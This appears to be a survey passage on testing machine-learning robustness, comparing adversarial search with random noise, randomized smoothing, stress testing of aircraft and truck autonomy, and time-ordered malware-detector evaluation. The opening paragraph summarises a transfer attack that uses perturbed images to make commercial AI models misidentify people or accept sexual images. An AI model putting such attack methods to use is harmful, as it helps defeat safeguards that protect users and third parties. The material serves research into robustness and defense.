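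An attacker does not need access to the target model's weights. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (May 2026) ran PGD on public CLIP models and showed the altered pictures to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept sexual images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The researchers consider these rates a lower limit, because an attacker can test several pictures privately and publish only one that works.

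### When the search finds nothing

A successful search proves that a failing input exists. If the search finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a WideResNet50 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, the network still classified 6.9% correctly after a three-step PGD attack, but only 0.01% after AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Stopping after the first attack would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

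Some defenses make the gradient useless without removing the failing inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways they do this. A defense may include a calculation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may alter each input at random, so the gradient changes with each attempt. Or it may pass the input through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defenses it examined from a leading machine-learning conference relied on these effects, and it presents attacks that overcome all three.

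Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some networks trained on voting data were so confident in their answers that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic made the gradient zero. PGD then had no direction to follow, so the networks looked robust. Changing the loss function solved the problem.

Testers therefore need to adapt the attack to the defense. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defenses that compress and reconstruct a picture before it is classified. One of them, Hyperprior, lost its apparent robustness, while another, which reconstructs pictures more realistically, held up well. Surviving an adapted attack is much better evidence of robustness than surviving a standard one, but it is not proof. Researchers have also used a checklist of five warning signs to detect hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient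 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the list does not cover every case, so a defense can pass it and still be weak.

The quality of the result thus depends on the attacker's skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) notes that even expert researchers find it hard to judge these defenses, and provides a benchmark for whether language models can break them without help. If they can, thorough searches will become easier for both testers and opponents.

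### Proof and its cost

When a search finds no failure, one may still exist, and formal verification can settle whether it does. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out many patterns without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard. As Webb and colleagues explain, this means the computing time for any exact method will probably grow explosively as networks get larger.

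A less computationally demanding approach calculates a region that contains every output the perturbations could produce, along with some that they could not. If the whole region is safe, the input is certified as robust, but if part of it is unsafe, the input may or may not be robust. Even this approach can require too much computation. When Webb and colleagues tried one such method on their small handwritten-digit classifier, it ran out of memory for pixel changes of up to 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

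Testers can combine certificates with attacks. Suppose that 30 of 50 pictures receive a certificate, an attack succeeds on 12, and the other 8 remain undecided. The model's adversarial robustness on these 50 pictures is then between 60% and 76%.

### Searching in a simulator

A collision usually results from a sequence of events rather than a single bad input, and a driving simulator may not provide gradients. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present a search for this situation. It looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

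maximize *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

where each *s* is a state of the simulation, each *a* is a disturbance such as sensor noise or another driver's move, and *E* is the set of failures. The probability matters because a collision is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car at the last moment, and engineers learn little from such a case. Reverse stress tests choose the most likely failing scenario for a similar reason.

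Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. At each moment of a simulated run, the program chooses the disturbances. It scores higher for more likely disturbances and loses points if the run ends without a collision. The penalty is smaller when the vehicles came close, so the program can learn from near misses before it causes a collision.

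Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They started 100 simulated encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble. The search produced a near-collision in 18 of them, while random sampling with the same computing time produced none. It also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, the system told all three pilots to hold the same vertical speed, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the system coordinated aircraft in pairs, so each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew of this flaw and was working on it.

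The 18% is the share of encounters that the search could steer into a near-collision, not an accident rate. In a separate evaluation, random simulation of nearly six million encounters put the near-collision rate of a later prototype at about 0.017%. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no near-collision, nobody knows whether one was possible.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested commercial software for self-driving trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a vehicle cutting into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. None of 2,000 random trials ended in a collision, which puts the collision rate under this noise below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. After training on 1,000 runs, 88% of which already ended in collisions, adaptive stress testing caused a collision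 in 94.6% of 300 new runs. When the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 meters in either direction, the trained program caused a collision in all 200 further runs. Someone who controlled the sensor errors could therefore have reused the attack without searching again.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly keeps the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It caused only 9 collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more plausible. Their average log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. A difference of 1 on this scale is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so the gap is very large, though part of it may reflect longer runs, because the score adds up over time. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not physically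 have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The researchers attributed the other five to the driving software.

### The worst population and the worst noise

Some researchers look for the worst distribution of inputs instead of the worst single input. How much a rare failure counts is then limited by how often it could occur under any of the allowed distributions.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, search existing test data for the group of a given size on which a model does worst. In an invented example, a loan model is wrong about 5% of salaried borrowers and 20% of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of all borrowers. The average error is 8%, but it is 20% in the worst fifth of borrowers, 12.5% in the worst two fifths and 10% in the worst three fifths. If the bank tolerates an error of 10%, the instability boundary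 is a group size of 60%.

The tester can also hold some characteristics constant. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how well a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would perform if doctors ordered a lab test for different patients. They kept the mix of ages, other demographic traits and sepsis cases the same, and varied only who received the test. A second model predicted how often the sepsis model would be wrong about each kind of patient. Among patients with similar characteristics, the method selected those with the highest predicted error, then corrected the resulting error estimate for the second model's mistakes.

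The researchers used test data on 10,000 emergency patients from a hospital where 11% of patients received the lab test. At another hospital in the same network, the rate was 23%. The worst group containing 39% of the first hospital's patients also had a rate of 23%, and the sepsis model's estimated accuracy on this group roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The first hospital's data were therefore enough to estimate the effect of a real change, but the researchers chose the 39% group because they knew the second hospital's testing rate. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only about 2% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time.

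The method can make rare cases more common, but it cannot create cases that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that emergency-room records cannot show how well a model would work in intensive care. For the same reason, the method would probably not have predicted the subprime failure from loans made in 1999, when lenders still screened most borrowers.

Wang and colleagues search for the worst noise distribution. They define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as the lowest probability, over a set of allowed noise distributions, that the model's answer stays correct. This value cannot be higher than the probabilistic robustness under any one of those distributions, or lower than the adversarial robustness. If every distribution is allowed, the value equals the adversarial robustness, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst perturbation.

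To estimate it, they combine several bell curves into one noise distribution and use gradients to adjust the curves until the noise causes as many errors as possible. They then draw random noise from this distribution and count the errors on new pictures. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct. The ranges for learned noise cover four versions, which differ in whether the noise may depend on the picture or its label.

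| Largest change per pixel (0–255 scale) | Uniform random noise | Learned noise | Ten-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 95.6–98.7% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 86.5–95.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 97.3% | 64.9–84.2% | 0.05% |

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the usual estimates, but it can still be too high. The worst noise that may depend on the picture should be at least as damaging as the worst noise that may not, because the first search can also choose the same noise for every picture. At the largest limit, however, 84.2% of pictures survived the picture-dependent noise and only 73.3% survived the independent kind. The picture-dependent search therefore missed the worst distribution by at least 10.9 percentage points, which shows that a search for the worst noise can fail in the same way as a search for the worst input.

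### The samplers' reply

Supporters of random stress object that the worst cases may never occur. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to steer aggressively against an instruction before obeying it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Attackers may also prefer simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their study of commercial models that a sticker or an unusual picture often works as well as an invisible change to the pixels, but they argue that invisibility matters when people trust a model's description of a picture they can see themselves.

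The choice of allowed perturbations is also as arbitrary as the choice of a noise distribution. In the table above, raising the limit from 4 to 16 brightness levels reduces ResNet18's score under attack from 34.9% to almost zero, and the experiment ties neither limit to a real attacker. Mądry and colleagues chose small pixel changes to represent pictures that look alike to people, and said the field needed broader measures of similarity. Testers who draw perturbations at random also have to choose a limit or a typical size, so this objection does not favor random stress.

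The strongest objection is that one bad input does not show how common failure is. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the scores of all four networks that Wang and colleagues tested to 0.01% or less, so a buyer could not use these scores to choose between them. Under uniform noise, the networks scored between 93.4% and 97.2%. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight autopilots and found that one that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one, so testers need to cover ordinary conditions as well.

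Advocates of search can accept all this when failures come from worn sensors or bad weather. But someone who profits from a model's error on a loan application or a picture posted online can keep trying different versions until one works, however rare that version is.

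## Whether failure under random noise predicts failure under attack

Random trials take less computation than a thorough search for the worst input, need no access to the model's gradients, and give results with error bars. For the simplest kind of model, testers can also use the failure rate under noise to work out how close the nearest failing input is, which saves a lot of work.

### Flat decision boundaries

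A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. It gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it is below. The inputs exactly at the threshold form the model's decision boundary, which is flat, like a wall through the space of all possible inputs. This boundary separates individual inputs, unlike an instability boundary, which separates test conditions. All the failing inputs lie on the far side of the decision boundary, in a region called a half-space.

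Suppose that a correctly classified input lies at a distance *d* from the wall, and that a tester adds independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of *σ* to every input value. Movement parallel to the wall changes nothing, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, however many values the input has. The model fails when this part exceeds *d*, so the failure rate is

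*μ* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell curve produces a value below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

*d* = −*σ* Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image when *σ* is 0.1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33*σ*, or about 0.23, from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a typical noisy copy is √3072 × 0.1, or about 5.54, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far. If the model relies on all the values about equally, an attacker can reach the error by changing each one by about one brightness level out of 255, while the noise changes a typical value by about 25 levels.

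### Random directions and chosen ones

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) measure the same gap differently. They move an input in a random direction until the model's answer changes, then compare that distance with the shortest distance to the decision boundary. For an input with *d* values, the random route is longer by a factor of about √*d*, because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary and only about 1/√*d* of each step leads towards it. For an ordinary ImageNet photograph, with about 150,000 values, the factor is close to 400. This is why a model can classify a visibly noisy image correctly and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

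"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" also covers an opponent with partial control, who looks for the most damaging combination of *m* randomly chosen directions, each a mixture of all the pixels. The smallest change that causes an error is then about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as it would be with full control, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. If the opponent controls 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, and a change of that size may still be hard to notice. One demonstration added faint copies of the words "NIPS," "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but a network classified it as a pineapple.

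For a model that is not linear, the result holds only if the decision boundary is nearly flat. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. A sharp bend leaves room only for a small ball. The curvature *κ* is 1 divided by the radius of the ball at the worst point, and the condition is

*κr* ≤ (0.2/*ζ*) × *m*/*d*

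where *r* is the shortest distance to the boundary and *ζ* is a correction close to 1 when *m* is in the hundreds or more. With 1% control, every ball must therefore have a radius of at least about 500 times *r*. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, the minimum is over 750,000 times *r*.

Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so the researchers checked the prediction directly on four image networks, using 1,000 pictures for each and an opponent who controlled 1% of the dimensions. The average distance was only 4% to 10% longer than predicted. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, by Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), extends the relation to other kinds of noise, including noise correlated between pixels, when the boundary is roughly flat near the input.

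The gap between noise and attack is much smaller for short forms than for pictures. For a loan application with ten numerical fields, the gap is a factor of √10, or about 3. If the model relies on only one field, the gap nearly disappears, because noise in that field pushes straight towards the boundary half the time. A bank can therefore learn much more from random trials about deliberate changes to numbers on a form than a camera maker can about deliberate changes to pixels.

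### Noise and search on the same pictures

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space relation on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the model failed on 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. A model trained to resist attacks deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

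An ImageNet picture of a panda shows how the prediction can mislead. At a noise level of 0.08, a model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The half-space relation then predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found an error at 0.024, where the model classified the picture as an indri, a kind of lemur. A tester who had seen only the poodle errors would have overestimated the safe distance about tenfold.

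The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for every model, however curved its boundary. If the model fails on a share *μ* of noisy copies, and *μ* is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. With a 1% failure rate and a *σ* of 0.1, at least half lie within 0.23 of an error. This limit does not apply to the original picture.

Failures in noise are strong evidence of errors near the original picture when the boundary is roughly flat, as it was for most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested, but they are not proof. Suppose a model fails on a CIFAR-10 picture only when the noise moves the picture more than 57.1*σ* in total, which happens in about 1% of trials. The nearest error is then 57.1*σ* from the original, and an opponent gains nothing by choosing the direction. Noise still causes failures because a typical noisy copy is already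 55.4*σ* from the original, only 1.7*σ* from failure.

### What a test without failures rules out

For a linear model, a tester can also use the relation when none of the *n* trials fails, to convert the bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate into a minimum distance to the nearest error.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | No error is nearer than |
|---|---|---|
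| 300 | 1% | 2.3*σ* |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.1*σ* |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.3*σ* |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 5.2*σ* |

Running a hundred times as many trials adds only about 1*σ* to the distance within which errors can be ruled out. With a *σ* of 0.1, ruling out every error within a distance of 1 would take about 4 × 10²³ error-free trials.

Heavier noise requires fewer trials. With a *σ* of 0.5, about 130 trials without a failure would rule out the same errors, but few models pass such a test. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of *σ* = 0.25, and it got only 62% of new pictures right under the same noise.

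If the boundary is curved, a noise test that finds no failures rules out less. Suppose the failing inputs form a cone that widens away from a CIFAR-10 image, with its tip almost touching the image and its sides at 45 degrees to its axis. In two dimensions, the cone would fill a quarter of the plane. In 3,072 dimensions, noise centered on the image would land in the cone less than once in 10⁴⁰⁰ trials. No practical random test would find the cone, but an attacker could reach it with a tiny change in the right direction.

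In a less extreme case, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3 (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*). The network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The researchers then used gradient search to move points along the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

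For a given error rate, errors are furthest from the average point when they form a single cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from a sphere. If the network's errors had this shape, 10 million clean draws on the inner sphere would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the average distance to an error was at least 0.22. The search found a shorter average distance, so the clean test was weaker evidence against nearby errors than it would have been if the errors formed a cap.

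Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could calculate its errors from its weights. After training on a million points, the boundary was in the wrong place along 325 of its 500 axes. The network again made no errors on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. In a separate experiment with the first kind of network, they searched for errors and found none when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though this does not prove there were none.

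### Noise training and attack training

If noise scores predicted attack scores, training that improved one should improve the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models trained on seven image datasets. In noise training, developers add random noise to the training pictures, while in attack training, usually called adversarial training, they search for a damaging change to each picture and train the model on the result. The table shows three ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. The noise limits are the largest change allowed to any color value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

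| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correct answers kept under noise up to 0.03 | Correct answers kept under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Attack | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Under attack, two of the three models get everything wrong and the third gets nearly half right, although the three differ by only two percentage points under light noise. From the noise results alone, a tester might reasonably treat them as equally robust.

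A model with a flat boundary shows how this can happen. Suppose the model relies equally on all 3,072 color values, and noise changes each one by a random amount up to some limit. Most of the changes cancel out. An attack with the same limit pushes every value in the harmful direction, so it changes the model's total by 96 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect (√3 × √3072). The model survives the attack only if its boundary is at least 96 standard deviations away. Even 300,000 noise trials without a failure would show only that the boundary was more than about 4.3 standard deviations away. If a model fails in 1% of trials, its boundary is only 2.3 standard deviations away, so the attack would also make it fail. Failure under noise therefore predicts failure under attack much better than success under noise predicts success under attack.

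More severe noise separates the three models better and ranks them in the same order as the attack, apart from the tie at zero. But it does not predict how models that are already fairly robust will rank under attack. Of the seven attack-based training methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the one with the best score under noise of up to 0.12 (95.5%) had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (44.0%).

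Attack training may also be the wrong choice for a user who faces only accidents. The noise scores cover only pictures that the model classified correctly without noise, and the attack-trained model started with fewer of them. Multiplying the noise score by the accuracy on unaltered pictures gives the share of all pictures that the model classified correctly both with and without noise. Under noise of up to 0.03, this share is about 93% for both the standard and the noise-trained model, but only 84% for the attack-trained one. Under noise of up to 0.12, it is 80% for the attack-trained model, 66% for the noise-trained model and 45% for the standard one.

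Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have little need for special noise training, because attack training also improves robustness to noise. The accuracy lost through attack training is a strong argument against this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to treat robustness to noise and robustness to attack as separate goals. For some kinds of problem, a model can withstand all but a small share of random perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning needs, while withstanding every perturbation can require far more data and reduce accuracy.

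### Noise as a screen

A noise test is still useful for exposing false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses for ImageNet classifiers that had seemed to resist attacks because they hid the gradient that attackers use to search for errors. The defenses included compressing the picture, reducing the number of brightness levels and resizing it at random. None improved accuracy under random noise. Noise trials don't use gradients, so a defense cannot pass them by hiding the gradient. Ford and colleagues argue that the developers could have found the problem themselves with this test.

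By the half-space relation, a defense that really moves the decision boundary away from an input should reduce the number of noisy copies that cross it. A defense that improves the attack score but not the noise score is therefore suspect. Checking for this requires only noisy copies of the test pictures.

The screen can also reject a defense that works. Mądry and colleagues had trained a handwritten-digit classifier that resisted small changes to every pixel. Ford and colleagues found that under bell-curve noise at a level of 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. This is probably because the model had learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes any change too small to push a pixel past the cutoff. Heavy noise pushes many pixels past it. The model's boundary is far from flat, so the half-space relation does not apply. A poor noise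 score is therefore a reason to attack the defense more carefully, not to reject it automatically.

### Fog and contrast

If no perturbation within a given limit can make a model fail on a picture, random noise within that limit can't either. But many everyday changes exceed the limits that researchers use for attacks. When a camera loses contrast, for example, large parts of the picture may change by much more than a few brightness levels.

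Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images, including images with fog and reduced contrast. Attack training raised average accuracy across all corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, and light noise training raised it to 81.2%. On the most severe loss of contrast, however, attack training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and light noise training lowered it to 19.4%. In severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% after attack training and to 38.0% after noise training. Testing only noise and attacks would have favored the models that did worst in fog. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that performance on fog and contrast fell under all the special training methods it compared.

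Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, suggest that noise training and attack training both teach a model to rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas of light and dark. This helps with noise, which mainly disturbs detail that changes from one pixel to the next, but it makes the model more vulnerable to fog and lost contrast, which mainly alter the broad areas. To test the idea, the researchers added noise of a fixed strength and varied how coarse its pattern was. The two specially trained models did much better than the ordinary model on fine patterns, but each made more than twice as many errors on the coarsest ones.

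The explanation is incomplete, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on random noise with the same mix of fine and coarse patterns as fog. The model became more robust to coarse patterns in general, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has a structure that random noise lacks, even when both have the same mix of patterns. AutoAugment, a method that trains on many different distortions, improved results on nearly all the corruptions. Testers likewise need a range of realistic changes alongside noise and attacks, because a model can do well on noise and attacks and still have a serious weakness.

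### Randomized smoothing

Random sampling can provide a guarantee against every small perturbation if the user changes how the model produces its answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that classifies many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common answer. The original model combined with this vote is called the smoothed model.

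Suppose the original model gives the winning answer on a share *p* of noisy copies. An opponent who moves the input by a distance *r* also moves the whole cloud of copies around it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, of all models with the same *p*, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of winning votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*). The answer keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every move shorter than

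*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

This is the same half-space relation, with *p* in place of 1 − *μ*. It assumes a flat boundary when applied to an ordinary model, and a curved boundary can bring errors closer. But a flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed model, so the guarantee holds for any original model. A narrow cone of errors beside the input cannot change the result, because hardly any noisy copies land in it.

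Cohen and colleagues estimate *p* by sampling, as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for *p* with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the candidate and the radius *R*. Otherwise, give no answer.

If *σ* is 0.5 and the candidate wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is about 1.1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

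The number of copies limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the lower limit for *p* is 0.001^(1/*n*), which caps the radius at about 3.2*σ* for 10,000 copies, 3.8*σ* for 100,000 and 4.3*σ* for a million. The splitting method of Webb and colleagues can measure much rarer failures, but Cohen and colleagues did not use it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee of its accuracy.

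A higher noise level also raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the results below for an earlier version of the method, in which a second network removes noise from each copy before classification. Each figure is the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that the smoothed model classified correctly with a guarantee at the given radius, using 10,000 copies per picture.

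| Noise level *σ* | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the cap and do not show that attacks at those distances would succeed. With a *σ* of 0.25, for example, 10,000 copies cannot certify any radius above about 0.8. Sun and colleagues reduce the trade-off by choosing a noise level for each picture. Their best single model certified 45.3% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. It did better than any fixed level at 2.0 but worse than the two lower levels at 0.5.

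Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, with up to 100,000 copies per picture. It proposes training a second network to predict the votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead estimates how much the radius shrinks when testers use fewer copies, and applies the estimate to models that process both pictures and text.

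Classifying a picture takes fewer noisy copies than certifying the result. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds per picture with 100 copies, but it gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also make the vote close, so that the model often gives no answer even within the certified radius.

A bank could smooth a loan model in the same way. Suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of $2,000 to the stated income, and the original model refuses 98% of the noisy copies of an honest application. The smoothed model would still refuse the applicant if a broker overstated the income by up to $4,100. The bank would have to base its decisions on the vote, because the guarantee does not cover the original model. It would also be somewhat less able to distinguish applicants whose incomes differ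 by a few thousand dollars. A broker could still get around the guarantee by adding $5,000 to the income, or by falsifying a field to which the bank had added no noise.

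## Whether past data contains the opponent

Records of what dishonest brokers tried last year may be a better guide to what they will try next than random noise, which is a poor one. In malware, spam and fraud detection, opponents produced part of the data. The people who wrote last year's malicious apps were trying to evade the detectors of the time. Training a detector on older apps and scoring it on last year's therefore tests it against real opponents' work. That work includes changes that a gradient search over small perturbations would not produce, such as a complete rewrite of an app.

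The objection is that those opponents were trying to fool other detectors. Suppose existing detectors mainly check the permissions an app requests. Malware authors learn to request fewer, but they have no reason to disguise the web addresses their apps contact. A new detector that relies on web addresses will then do well on all the recorded malware, including the newest, and start to fail once malware authors learn what it checks. Some old tricks will also work on the new detector, just as pictures altered to fool public image models fooled commercial ones. But the records don't show what opponents will do once the new detector is in use.

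### Malware detectors in time order

The most detailed evidence comes from Android apps, because a public collection called AndroZoo holds millions of dated apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin looks for features such as permissions and suspicious function calls, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others. They measured each detector's F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where the precision *P* is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the recall *R* is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

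The malware detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes apps from all years. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of almost every family in the training set, so the detector recognizes their relatives in the test set. In real use, it also has to detect families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

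Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by spotting functions that Android added later.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

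The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of apps that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 of those and 18 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, the same detector flags 720 of those and only 2 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.89.

To summarize performance over time, the researchers use a measure called Area Under Time:

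AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *P*ₖ is the performance in test period *k*, usually the F1 score for a month, and *N* is the number of periods. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 in four successive months, the AUT is (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.68. A single number makes detectors easy to compare, but it does not show the instability boundary. With a tolerance of 0.65, this detector fails from about halfway through the four months, while one with a steady F1 of 0.68 has about the same AUT and never fails.

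Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the test on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs. In cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. Trained only on apps from 2014, they had AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49 over the next four years. Drebin's yearly AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in the third and fourth.

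The longer record also overturned a 2018 result in which a neural network, DeepDrebin, seemed to age better than the traditional detectors. DeepDrebin had a higher AUT than Drebin in the second test year (0.55 against 0.51) but a lower one in the third (0.35 against 0.39). In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call this kind of effect "temporal luck." On one dataset, they trained detectors on a single year and tested them on the next. A detector called MalScan had an AUT of 0.83 when tested on 2018 but no more than 0.53 on any earlier year. A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have ranked it above Drebin, which beat it in the other three years. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over successive years, much as in rolling validation, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT.

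### What retraining achieved

Kan and colleagues then retrained both detectors every month on the apps from all the months so far, with correct labels. This raised the AUT to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, still below the cross-validation scores. They conclude that even with retraining, classifiers "may not remain consistent over time."

Retraining on everything also required 201,490 new labels over four years, or about 4,200 a month. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, or about 2,400 a month. Labeling only the 1% of apps that the detectors were least sure about took 1,993 labels in total and achieved nearly half of the improvement from full retraining.

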